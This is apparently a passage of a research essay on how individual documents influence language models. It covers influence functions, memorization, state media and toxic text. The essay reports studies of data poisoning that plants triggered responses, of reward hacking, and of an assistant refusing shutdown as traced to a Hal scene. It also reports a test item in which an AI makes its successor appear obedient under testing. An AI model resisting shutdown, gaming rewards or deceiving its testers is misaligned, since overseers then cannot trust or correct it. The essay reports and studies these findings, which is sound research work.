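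Suppose a model has one parameter, p, the probability that the next reply in a forum thread is rude, and trains on N replies, of which 20% are rude. The average loss is lowest at p = 0.20. Adding one more rude reply raises the best p by about 0.8/N, and adding one more polite reply lowers it by about 0.2/N. If N is a million, the polite reply lowers the probability of rudeness by about 0.00002 percentage points. If N is 50, the reduction is about 0.4 points.

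The polite reply has a quarter of the rude one's effect on the model because the model already assigned politeness a higher probability. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to shape AI by setting a good example, since politeness changes a model least where most people are already polite.

A real model has billions of parameters, which affect one another's predictions, but the estimate has the same form:

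change in f ≈ −(1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here f is the quantity we want to know about, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. ∇L is the gradient of the new document's loss, or how that loss changes as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the parameter shift most in directions where it would sharply raise that average loss. ∇f then converts the remaining shift into a change in f. The 1/N is the same dilution as in the forum example.

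Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used approximate influence functions on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They scored 512-token passages by how much each would raise the log-probability of a given answer. A score of 1 means that adding one copy of the passage to the training data multiplies the answer's probability by e, or about 2.7. Across the eight prompts they plotted, no passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1, an increase in probability of about 11%, were rare. They concluded that the answers came from the combined contributions of many passages.

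However, a few passages can have influence far out of proportion to their share of the tokens. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt.

The most influential passages also differed with model size. One test used an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages only shared words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. A post may therefore influence answers that share its theme but little of its wording, as the public-example hypothesis requires. But Grosse and colleagues studied models before post-training, so their results concern the responses a model can produce and don't establish which ones the finished assistant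 would give.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the scores. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions are a poor match for the results of actually retraining a neural network, and that they instead describe a more local kind of change. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed badly in most of their tests. One reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

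In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence functions against retraining. They removed every sentence containing a certain fact or grammatical construction from the training text of small models, and confirmed that the retrained models no longer handled it correctly. They then tested whether influence functions, applied to the original models, would identify the removed sentences. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the fact or construction. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds that BM25, a keyword-ranking formula, beats these methods on some benchmarks and loses on others, and that redundant text makes tracing harder. The general pattern, that many texts make small and unequal contributions, is more believable than the score of any one post.

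### Training with and without a document

With smaller models, researchers can afford to do the retraining. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents. Any given document was therefore in the data of roughly 100 models and missing from the other 300. They defined the counterfactual memorization of a document x as:

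mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the fraction of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly as its first guess. If models trained on a blog post get 50% of its tokens right and the others get 35%, the post's score is the difference, 0.15. Near-copies tend to lower the score, because a model that wasn't trained on one copy was usually trained on another. Among documents with near-copies, the correlation between the score and the number of copies was −0.39.

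Zhang and colleagues used the same subtraction to measure a training document's influence on another text, but with accuracy measured on that other text. For most test articles, every individual training document had an influence close to zero. The largest value they show, 0.378, came from a training document identical to the test article. The influence was 0.067 between two reports of the same ice hockey game and 0.036 between two reports of a turkey recall. When the influence was below 0.02, they could see no relation between the documents.

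One document made a clear difference mainly when the model had to predict the same story again. Even this probably overstates the effect in practice, since each model went through its data 60 times. But Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would show strong influence between texts with similar meanings and different wording, and the Hal passage seems to support this.

A text with a low score may still have taught the model something. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) warns that a document's own score can underestimate how well a model has memorized it, because other documents contribute to the memorization. If a model learns a repair from five bloggers who all explain it, each blogger may have almost no marginal influence.

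In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested the effect of a single exposure. They trained 32 models, each with 124 million parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens each. In 24 of the runs, they inserted a 194-token passage into one batch near the start. A third of these passages described a real person named Jimmie Nicol, a third described the invented Gizmo Harrington, and the rest were random characters. Each run had a twin that was bit-for-bit identical until the passage appeared. The passage made up one part in 13 million of the training text, about half the ten-year blogger's share of DeepSeek-V4's corpus.

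Fifty steps later, models that had read one of the two prose passages gave its tokens about 4% more probability than models that had read the other. After the remaining 9,000 or so steps, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either passage. The name Gizmo Harrington appeared nowhere else in the corpus, but it did not detectably help the models retain the passage that contained it.

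This is the best direct evidence that a model can learn something from one short text and then lose it, but it is weaker than the title suggests. By the paper's figures, the final test on the Jimmie Nicol passage could have missed an effect larger than the original one. For Gizmo Harrington, it could have missed an effect up to about two thirds the size of the original. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the passage appeared early in their training, whereas a blogger's texts appear throughout.

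### When a small number of documents is enough

Dilution has an important exception in documents that an attacker writes to make a model respond in a particular way to a particular cue. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested such documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. A small, nearly fixed number of documents taught the model the response at every size, even though their share of the corpus fell by a factor of about 43 from the smallest corpus to the largest.

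That seems to contradict Wei and colleagues, who found that larger corpora dilute what a model remembers. The results may differ because Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size, while Souly and colleagues used bigger models for bigger corpora, and a bigger model may learn more from each exposure. The two studies also measured different things, so their results may not conflict.

A planted response to a rare cue is much narrower than a value, so it doesn't show that a few dozen determined people could plant kindness in the same way. For example, a model might be trained to answer in verse whenever a certain nonsense word appears. Because the word occurs nowhere else in the corpus, no other text trains the model to respond to it differently, and the model can learn the habit without changing how it responds when the word is absent.

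Patience has no such cue, because a patient model would have to show it in situations as different as a user misreading a tax form and another asking the same question for the third time. The corpus already contains an enormous number of examples of how people react in situations like these. A handful of new documents would have to outweigh them all or somehow change what the model learns from them. Souly and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that one person could teach a model what an unusual name or phrase means, but it gives no reason to think that person could change how the model behaves when that name or phrase doesn't come up.

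### The traces of Gwern and Sydney

Two well-known stories seem to show one person's writing leaving a mark on a model, and both involve a distinctive name.

Gwern says that the mentor character that bears his name "apparently" often appears when a conversation becomes self-referential or the model starts to discuss what it is. Janus, a pseudonymous observer of language models, traced the character to Gwern's writing. Gwern also says that models can identify his anonymous comments and imitate his style.

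Models quite plausibly associate Gwern's name with this subject, since he has written about it at length for years. But the character is poorly documented, because Gwern's essay reports it at second hand and gives no transcripts or counts. Other people have also discussed him widely, so the character may come as much from what they said as from his own writing. A fair test would sample a base model many times on the same kinds of conversation and count how often Gwern appears compared with other AI writers. Even if he appeared much more often, the test would show only that the character appears in certain conversations, not whether his outlook had affected the model's default voice.

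Gwern's other example is Kevin Roose's article about Sydney, which The New York Times published on 16 February 2023, nine days after Microsoft announced the Bing chatbot (Willison, *Notes from Bing Chat*). The article didn't create the persona. Fortune (2023) describes a November 2022 exchange in which Sydney allegedly told a user, "You are irrelevant and doomed."

Roose reports in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024) that readers had spent months sending him screenshots of chatbots that seemed oddly hostile to him. In the extract that Longreads published, he says that a version of Meta's Llama 3, released more than a year after Sydney, answered a question about how it felt about him with a rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." He argues that these systems were hostile because they had learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot.

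This is better documented than the Gwern character, because there are quoted answers and Llama 3 had no connection with Microsoft, but the evidence is still anecdotal. Users are more likely to send a journalist a strange answer than a dull one, and some of the chatbots may have found his article by searching. The question put to Llama also invited it to play a part in a famous story. Anyone can test this by downloading Llama 3, asking it the same question a thousand times with search off, and then repeating the test with the names of other technology reporters.

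Even if the hostility came from training, we can infer little from it about one article's marginal influence. Many publications retold the story, so Llama 3 probably trained on a great many accounts of it. The effect Roose describes is also tied to his name, much like a planted response, and he offers no evidence that Llama became ruder to anyone else.

Roose's article may have had a larger effect by alarming the people who build AI than by becoming training data. A year after his conversation with Sydney, he wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the most common complaint he heard about chatbots was that they were too boring, and he raised the possibility that the backlash against Sydney was partly responsible. If so, he influenced later AI, and could have done so even if no model had ever trained on his writing.

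## Testing whether writing about AI changes how AI behaves

Kevin Roose's article was about one chatbot, but people wrote about dangerous machines long before chatbots existed. If models learn what an AI assistant is like from that writing, they may learn to deceive their users or to resist being switched off. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned because it goes against what developers and users want. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that describing such behaviour helps to cause it.

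### From essays to a first experiment

The idea grew out of essays. In *Simulators* (2022), janus, who traced the Gwern character to Gwern's writing, distinguished a language model from the characters it produces. The model can simulate many characters, and the helpful assistant is only one of them.

Alex Turner of Google DeepMind turned this into a testable worry in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025). He argues that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about AIs with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. Part of his evidence is the scene of Hal pleading to stay, which Grosse and colleagues had linked to a model's refusal to be shut down. A commenter replied that Turner had left out the next most influential passage, which suggested that a model can learn about self-preservation without any fiction about AI. In Transformer's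 *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner called self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical".

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the void* (2025) that developers described the assistant in so little detail that models fill in its personality from what people have written about AI. A reader commented that post-training might not fix this because many characters, including one only pretending to be good, would give acceptable answers during training. Text about misaligned AI could influence which of these characters the model adopts, even if they all give the same answers in training. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that talking about future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

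The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, is more sceptical still. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining influences a model's values much less than post-training does. For example, Claude behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not much like the Terminator. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, although most people who write online care less about animal rights.

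The same article describes an Anthropic experiment by Hu and colleagues (2025) on reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They trained one copy of Claude on fake documents reporting that Claude does this constantly, and another on documents reporting that it never does. The first copy cheated more often, but most of the difference vanished after post-training that addressed the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues added the documents by fine-tuning, a separate round of training that makes them more prominent to the model, whereas real writing about AI is scattered through a huge pretraining corpus. Turner told a commenter he wanted to see whether the effect stayed strong when researchers mixed such text into pretraining.

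### One model, four versions of the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining. The intended difference was how much of the text was about AI and how the AIs in it behaved.

Tice and colleagues trained the baseline model on the unfiltered web text. For another model, they removed most writing about AI by deleting every document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of what was left. They trained the remaining two models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up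 about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AIs that chose a misaligned action under pressure, and the other's described AIs that chose an aligned one. Other language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, film summaries and science fiction.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible answers each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of them from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the goals its developers have written down, though the model's own preferences may then disappear. Or it can make the successor loyal to the model's values and make it look obedient when anyone tests it.

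Tice and colleagues told each model that it was an AI and recorded how often it picked the misaligned answer. They then gave all four models the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and repeated the test. The last column below shows the results when they also told the model in the prompt that it was helpful, honest and harmless.

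| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The drop from 45% to 31% comes closest to measuring the public's influence, because it resulted from removing text that people had published. It suggests that the web's writing about AI, overall, leads a base model to predict worse behaviour from an AI assistant. The much larger drop to 9% came from text that researchers had commissioned for the purpose.

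Timing made a large difference. Tice and colleagues also tried adding about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents only during midtraining, a tenth of the amount they had spread through the whole of training. Aligned documents lowered the rate of misaligned answers on the article questions to 6%. Adding the same documents in a short extra stage at the very end instead lowered it to 0.9%. Misaligned documents raised the rate to 67% in midtraining and 74% at the end. After post-training, the models trained on aligned documents in midtraining or at the end chose the misaligned answer 14% and 9% of the time, respectively, still far less often than the baseline.

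A developer who wants this effect therefore doesn't need to rebuild the whole corpus. The result is less encouraging for members of the public, because developers choose their text most carefully during midtraining.

### Bad examples that helped

The oddest number in the table is the 21% for the model trained on extra examples of misaligned AI. This model started out slightly worse than the baseline but was clearly better after identical post-training. If bad examples simply taught bad behaviour, it should have stayed worse.

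Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early in training makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. A model with a clear idea of what deception is may need fewer corrections to stop deceiving. But this can't fully explain the results, because models that saw the misaligned documents only in midtraining or only at the end chose the misaligned answer 42% and 43% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the baseline. The same kind of document therefore made the finished assistant better or worse depending on when the model trained on it. It also remains unclear why the model that had trained on misaligned documents from the start became much less misaligned early in midtraining, even though the share of such documents in its training text had not changed.

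Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones, which was a surprise. Part of the reason may be that the aligned documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about AIs in high-stakes situations, so it may have been less prepared to refuse the harmful option.

The improvement may also have come from the aligned documents' resemblance to the test. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents for each article question and none for the textbook questions. The model still improved on the textbook questions, which shows that it had not just memorized answers. But the two sets of questions cover similar dilemmas in the same format, so the model didn't have to generalize very far.

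Further tests support the duller explanation. Tice and colleagues tried midtraining on about 880 million tokens of rewritten classics, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The classics worked far less well than 500 million tokens of targeted documents. The researchers suggest that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to generalize from a loyal fictional companion to a decision about its own shutdown. Personality questionnaires gave similar results. The aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely affected broader traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences.

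The aligned documents also did not protect the models against bad training later. When the researchers trained the four models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, all of them began to give disturbing answers on unrelated subjects.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

A two-choice question measures which answer a model predicts an AI would pick, rather than what the model would do over a long task with access to somebody's files. These questions are also easy, because current commercial models can already identify the answer their developers want. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time under the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to pick what a misaligned AI would choose.

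Ordinary training can produce similar scores without any special documents. The researchers gave their questions to OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size, and it chose the misaligned answer 8% of the time under that prompt, slightly better than the 9% for the model trained on aligned examples. The comparison is rough because OLMo 2's training differed throughout, but it suggests that the baseline's 34% is a poor guide to how a finished assistant normally behaves.

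Training each model cost about $35,000, and Tice and colleagues could afford only one run for each condition, so nobody knows how much two models trained on the same text would have differed by chance. Their published error margins of only a couple of percentage points cover changes in the wording and order of the options, but not differences between training runs.

Another weakness of the baseline is that it had the strongest tendency of the four models to answer by position. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the baseline's 45% may therefore come from that habit rather than from what it learned about AI. This matters because the 14-point gap between the baseline and the filtered model is the only figure we have for the effect of real public writing.

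### Larger models and harder tests

OpenAI repeated part of the experiment in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), using a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues had released, one on the same number of misaligned documents, and one on neither. They then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar problems, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide any effect of the documents.

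On the original two-choice questions, the three copies finished in the expected order, with smaller gaps and much better scores. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. One used real, anonymized ChatGPT conversations that tended to make models deceptive. Another checked whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. On most of these chat tests, the copy trained on documents about treacherous AIs did about as well as the one trained on documents about trustworthy AIs, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on the treacherous-AI documents did better. There was no overall difference among the three on tests in which the models acted on their own, for example by writing code for an impossible task.

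OpenAI hypothesizes that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, a novelist who invents a murderous robot might have much the same influence as one who invents a loyal robot. The researchers tried only one kind of document, and they acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Still, the study is the most direct test so far of whether the effect extends to a model close to a commercial one, and the effect mostly did not appear outside the original questions.

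A later experiment comes closer to testing the argument in the comments on *the void*, that the documents a model reads determine which character it becomes when its training examples fit more than one. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world of trading ships in which an AI dispatcher chooses a crew for each voyage, either by taking the cheapest or by following a charter of fair rules. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required, so the examples didn't show the dispatcher's motive.

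When the charter and the profit motive later favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second copy, which had read about profit-seeking dispatchers before training on the same kind of ambiguous examples, chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. The models' earlier reading therefore determined which motive they learned.

Baines and colleagues undid this by replacing just 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher put profit above the charter. The first copy then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. Yet in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so anyone who had only chatted with it would have thought the documents had worked.

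Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but not in the later examples, and the researchers tested these too. The documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with the two rules from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those rules with general descriptions of dispatchers who obeyed them. This suggests that models learn more from an account of an AI doing the right thing in a particular case than from an essay praising good AI.

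*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, offers more favourable evidence. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents that discussed a Model Spec, a statement of how a model should behave. Two models that then received identical training adopted different values, depending on which Model Spec their documents had discussed. The researchers also report that the method substantially reduced misaligned behaviour when models acted on their own, which OpenAI's documents had not done.

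These results are more consistent than they first appear. Documents about AI can influence how a model behaves when its later training leaves the choice open, and they work best when they closely match the situation the model will face. Li and colleagues wrote their documents about the same specification that the later training was meant to teach. In contrast, the web's writing about AI includes product reviews and robot jokes as well as essays on deception, and no one has arranged for post-training to build on any of it.

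### One writer's share of the effect

Turner doubted from the start that writers could make a difference by censoring themselves, given the trillions of other tokens in a corpus. AI Futures Project calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". The filtering experiment lets us roughly estimate the size of such a contribution.

Tice and colleagues removed about 46.5 billion tokens of AI-related text from the pretraining corpus, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 14 percentage points. Suppose that the ten-year blogger writes only about AI and that all 4.9 million tokens survive the filters. They would equal about one part in 9,500 of the text that the researchers removed. If each token contributed equally to the effect, the blogger's part of it would be

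14 points ÷ 9,500 ≈ 0.0015 points

This is about one changed answer in 67,000, or one for every 25 times a model answered the full set of article questions.

Nothing in the study supports the assumption that all the text contributes equally. The researchers compared a corpus containing all of the AI text with one containing almost none, and tested no amounts in between. The models' answers settled early in midtraining, which suggests that the first documents count for more than later ones. If the same is true of pretraining, one more blog added to the existing 46.5 billion tokens would have less than an equal share of the effect, though a blog unlike anything else in the corpus might have more.

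We can't be sure of the direction of the effect either. The filter removed friendly, neutral and hostile writing about AI, so the 14 points are the net effect of all of it. Adding misaligned documents could make the finished assistant better or worse, so writers can't assume that warnings about deceptive AI do harm or that hopeful stories do good.

The blogger's writing would make up an even smaller share of the AI-related text in a commercial corpus. If 9.3% of DeepSeek-V4's 32 trillion tokens were about AI, the same proportion as in this experiment, the blogger's work would be about one part in 600,000 of the AI-related text. The straight-line estimate would then fall to roughly 0.00002 points, before accounting for filters or post-training.

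The effect could be much larger if a developer singled out the blogger's work. In the late-insertion test, 500 million tokens at the end of training moved the base model by 44 points. Ten years of blogging is about 1% of that many tokens, so its proportional share of the effect would be 0.4 points, nearly 300 times the first estimate. But the blogger would have had to spend those ten years writing about the dilemmas in the test, and the developer would have had to save the blog for the final stage of training. The developer could more easily generate the text with another model. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for roughly a billion tokens of synthetic documents, and at that price, as much text as the blogger wrote would cost about $2.50.

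## Testing whether ordinary conduct changes a model's values

Most people seldom write about AI. They argue about politics, answer strangers' questions, complain about deliveries and sometimes insult each other. The parenting version of the public-example hypothesis is true only if text like this changes how a model behaves, even on subjects the text never mentions.

### Knowing a view, voicing it and favouring it

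A model trained on thousands of articles praising a government may be able to describe the government's view, or argue for it in a speech written for an official, without favouring it by default. The training comes close to changing the model's values only if it makes the model more likely to answer favourably when a user simply asks whether the country is democratic.

To test for a change in values, researchers have to ask the model neutral questions and compare its answers with those of a model that wasn't trained on the articles.

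### State media and default answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six linked studies. One compared the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the documents (1.64%) shared long passages with these articles. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which suggests that other websites had spread most of the wording.

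Commercial models have probably trained on this material too. When the researchers gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word. But this shows only that the models memorized those phrases.

To find out whether such text changes default answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on state-controlled news that the government hadn't scripted, matched for topic and date, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All of them then received the same instruction training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy answered Chinese-language questions about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did in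 nearly 80% of comparisons. The other two sets of text had the same effect, but more weakly. When the researchers asked "Is China an autocracy?", the copy trained on 64,000 web pages answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

This is causal evidence that political text can change a model's default. The 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, and two identical models would score 50%, so the result is less dramatic than it looks. Llama 2 had also seen little other Chinese text that could offset the articles, and it was trained on them last, when text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely this resembles the training of commercial models.

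Their evidence about commercial models is correlational. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English, translated so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, when it wasn't. The researchers also tested 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

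State media in the training data would produce both patterns, but other causes might too. People who write in Chinese may think better of China for reasons unrelated to state media, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeat the phrase test and both language comparisons with the newest models available at publication, and report that the results replicated. This makes it less likely that the findings were specific to GPT-3.5, but it strengthens only the correlational evidence.

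They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. Someone setting a good example has none of these advantages. A blogger who posted every day would need more than 17 years to write 6,400 posts, and the 3.1 million matching documents are about 850 times as many as ten years of daily posts. A state can also censor people who disagree. A million courteous strangers could match the volume, but they would write about different subjects in different words.

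### Training on popular tweets

Propaganda has a position to pass on, whereas most social media posts have only a manner. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether training on trivial but engaging posts damages a model. From a million public Twitter posts, they picked short ones that had attracted more than 500 likes, replies and shares. For comparison, they picked long posts that had attracted none. Each set came to about 1.2 million tokens. They continued training four existing assistants on these sets, gave them 5,000 instruction examples and tested them. They also tried mixtures of the two sets on one of the four, Llama 3 8B, with these results:

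| Test, scored from 0 to 100 | Before the posts | Ignored posts only | One fifth popular posts | Popular posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy on a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 75.7 |

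Training on the popular posts clearly did more damage, but training on the ignored ones also did some. The model's psychopathy score rose from 2 to 40 after it trained on long tweets that nobody had liked. The researchers also tried a second definition of junk, using GPT-4o mini to sort posts into high-quality and sensational ones. The risk of following harmful instructions rose to 83.8 after training on the high-quality posts and 84.4 after training on the sensational ones, so almost all of the increase came from training on tweets, regardless of their quality. Xing and colleagues cite earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

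The column where one fifth of the posts are popular matters most for the public-example hypothesis. Its scores are almost identical to those for ignored posts alone, which suggests that popular posts do little extra harm when they are a minority. Popular posts would make up a far smaller share of a commercial corpus.

The experiment offers some support for the idea that manners spread from one setting to another. The model did worse on science questions largely because it stopped reasoning before it answered. After training on the popular posts, it gave no reasoning in 84% of its failures. It had probably learned from short posts to write short answers, and did the same on the exam. Length explains only part of the decline, since popularity alone lowered the science score more (16.6 points) than shortness alone (10.0), and it isn't clear why. Even after training on 50,000 instruction examples,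 the model remained about 17 points below its original level on the science questions.

Still, the name "brain rot" overstates these results. The main comparison covers only four models, and the personality scores changed erratically. Under the second definition of junk, for example, the psychopathy score was 46 after training on only sensational posts, but 9 when a fifth of the posts were high-quality. That was lower than the score after training on high-quality posts alone. The researchers also never compared kind posts with cruel ones.

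### Insults that make a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, came closer to testing cruelty, and did so in pretraining. They trained models with about a billion parameters from scratch on C4, a corpus whose makers had removed pages containing "bad words", and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%, and they trained two models on each mixture. They had the models continue passages about minorities and other groups, and an automatic scorer rated the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100.

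The base models did become more toxic, with the score rising from 41.4 to 49.5 when 4chan made up 10% of the corpus. Suppose that the effect is proportional to the amount of toxic text, and that the ten-year blogger wrote nothing but abuse. If all of it got into DeepSeek-V4's corpus, it would make up one part in 6.6 million and raise the score by about 0.00001 points, before the developer corrected anything.

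Correction turned the result around. The table gives the toxicity scores after each method:

| Method of correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

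To steer the model, the researchers find a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to toxic text, then push the activity away from that direction as the model writes. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on little abusive text mixes its representation of abuse with unrelated ideas, and that training on more of it produces a cleaner representation, which developers can suppress without disturbing much else. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 4chan text.

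The benefit peaked when 4chan text made up about 10% to 15% of the corpus. It was small with ordinary fine-tuning, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting normal text. The models were also tiny, and the comparison corpus was unusually clean. But the pattern resembles a result from Tice and colleagues, whose model behaved better than the baseline after being trained from the start on stories of treacherous AI. An insult may make the base model slightly ruder but the finished assistant slightly politer. That isn't a good reason to post one, since the web already has plenty of abuse and developers can add as much of it to the training data as they like.

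### How bad advice calls up a bad character

Bad conduct on one subject can spread to others, at least in fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In a 2025 OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

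To find out why, they separated the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to be active on a particular kind of text. The feature that controlled the effect most strongly was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Boosting it made the normal GPT-4o misaligned, while suppressing it made the already misaligned models less so.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including some villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful mechanic to tell a driver to ignore failing brakes, so fine-tuning on bad car advice can reduce the loss by making the villain more prominent. The model then takes on the villain's other habits too. The car advice doesn't have to mention bank robbery, because the model has already learned about it from novels, films and forums.

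If this is right, the public's writing supplies the characters a model can play, and the developer's later training determines which one it plays. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for web pages that describe these characters. They found similar features in four open models and ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated them. The high-ranking documents included fan-site pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and political blogs and opinion pieces. Mocking pages on almost any subject activated the sarcasm features. Because the models' actual training data isn't public, the ranking can show what kind of text fits the features but not which pages created them.

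In a more encouraging result from the same study, the researchers boosted a feature associated with polite expressions of uncertainty, and the model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.5% to 1.25%. The model may therefore connect courteous phrasing with good behaviour more generally. But they did this by altering the model's internal activity directly, not by training it on courteous text.

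Fine-tuning on text written by people produced surprisingly few misaligned answers. Vetter and colleagues took documents that strongly activated three of the features, edited them into answers to invented questions, and fine-tuned models on them. No model gave misaligned answers more than 4.6% of the time, and about a third of the answers from the model that reached this rate were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. These raised that model's rate from 4.6% to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. When the new questions and answers were based on random documents instead, the same model's rate was 4.0%, so the content of the feature-activating documents did contribute.

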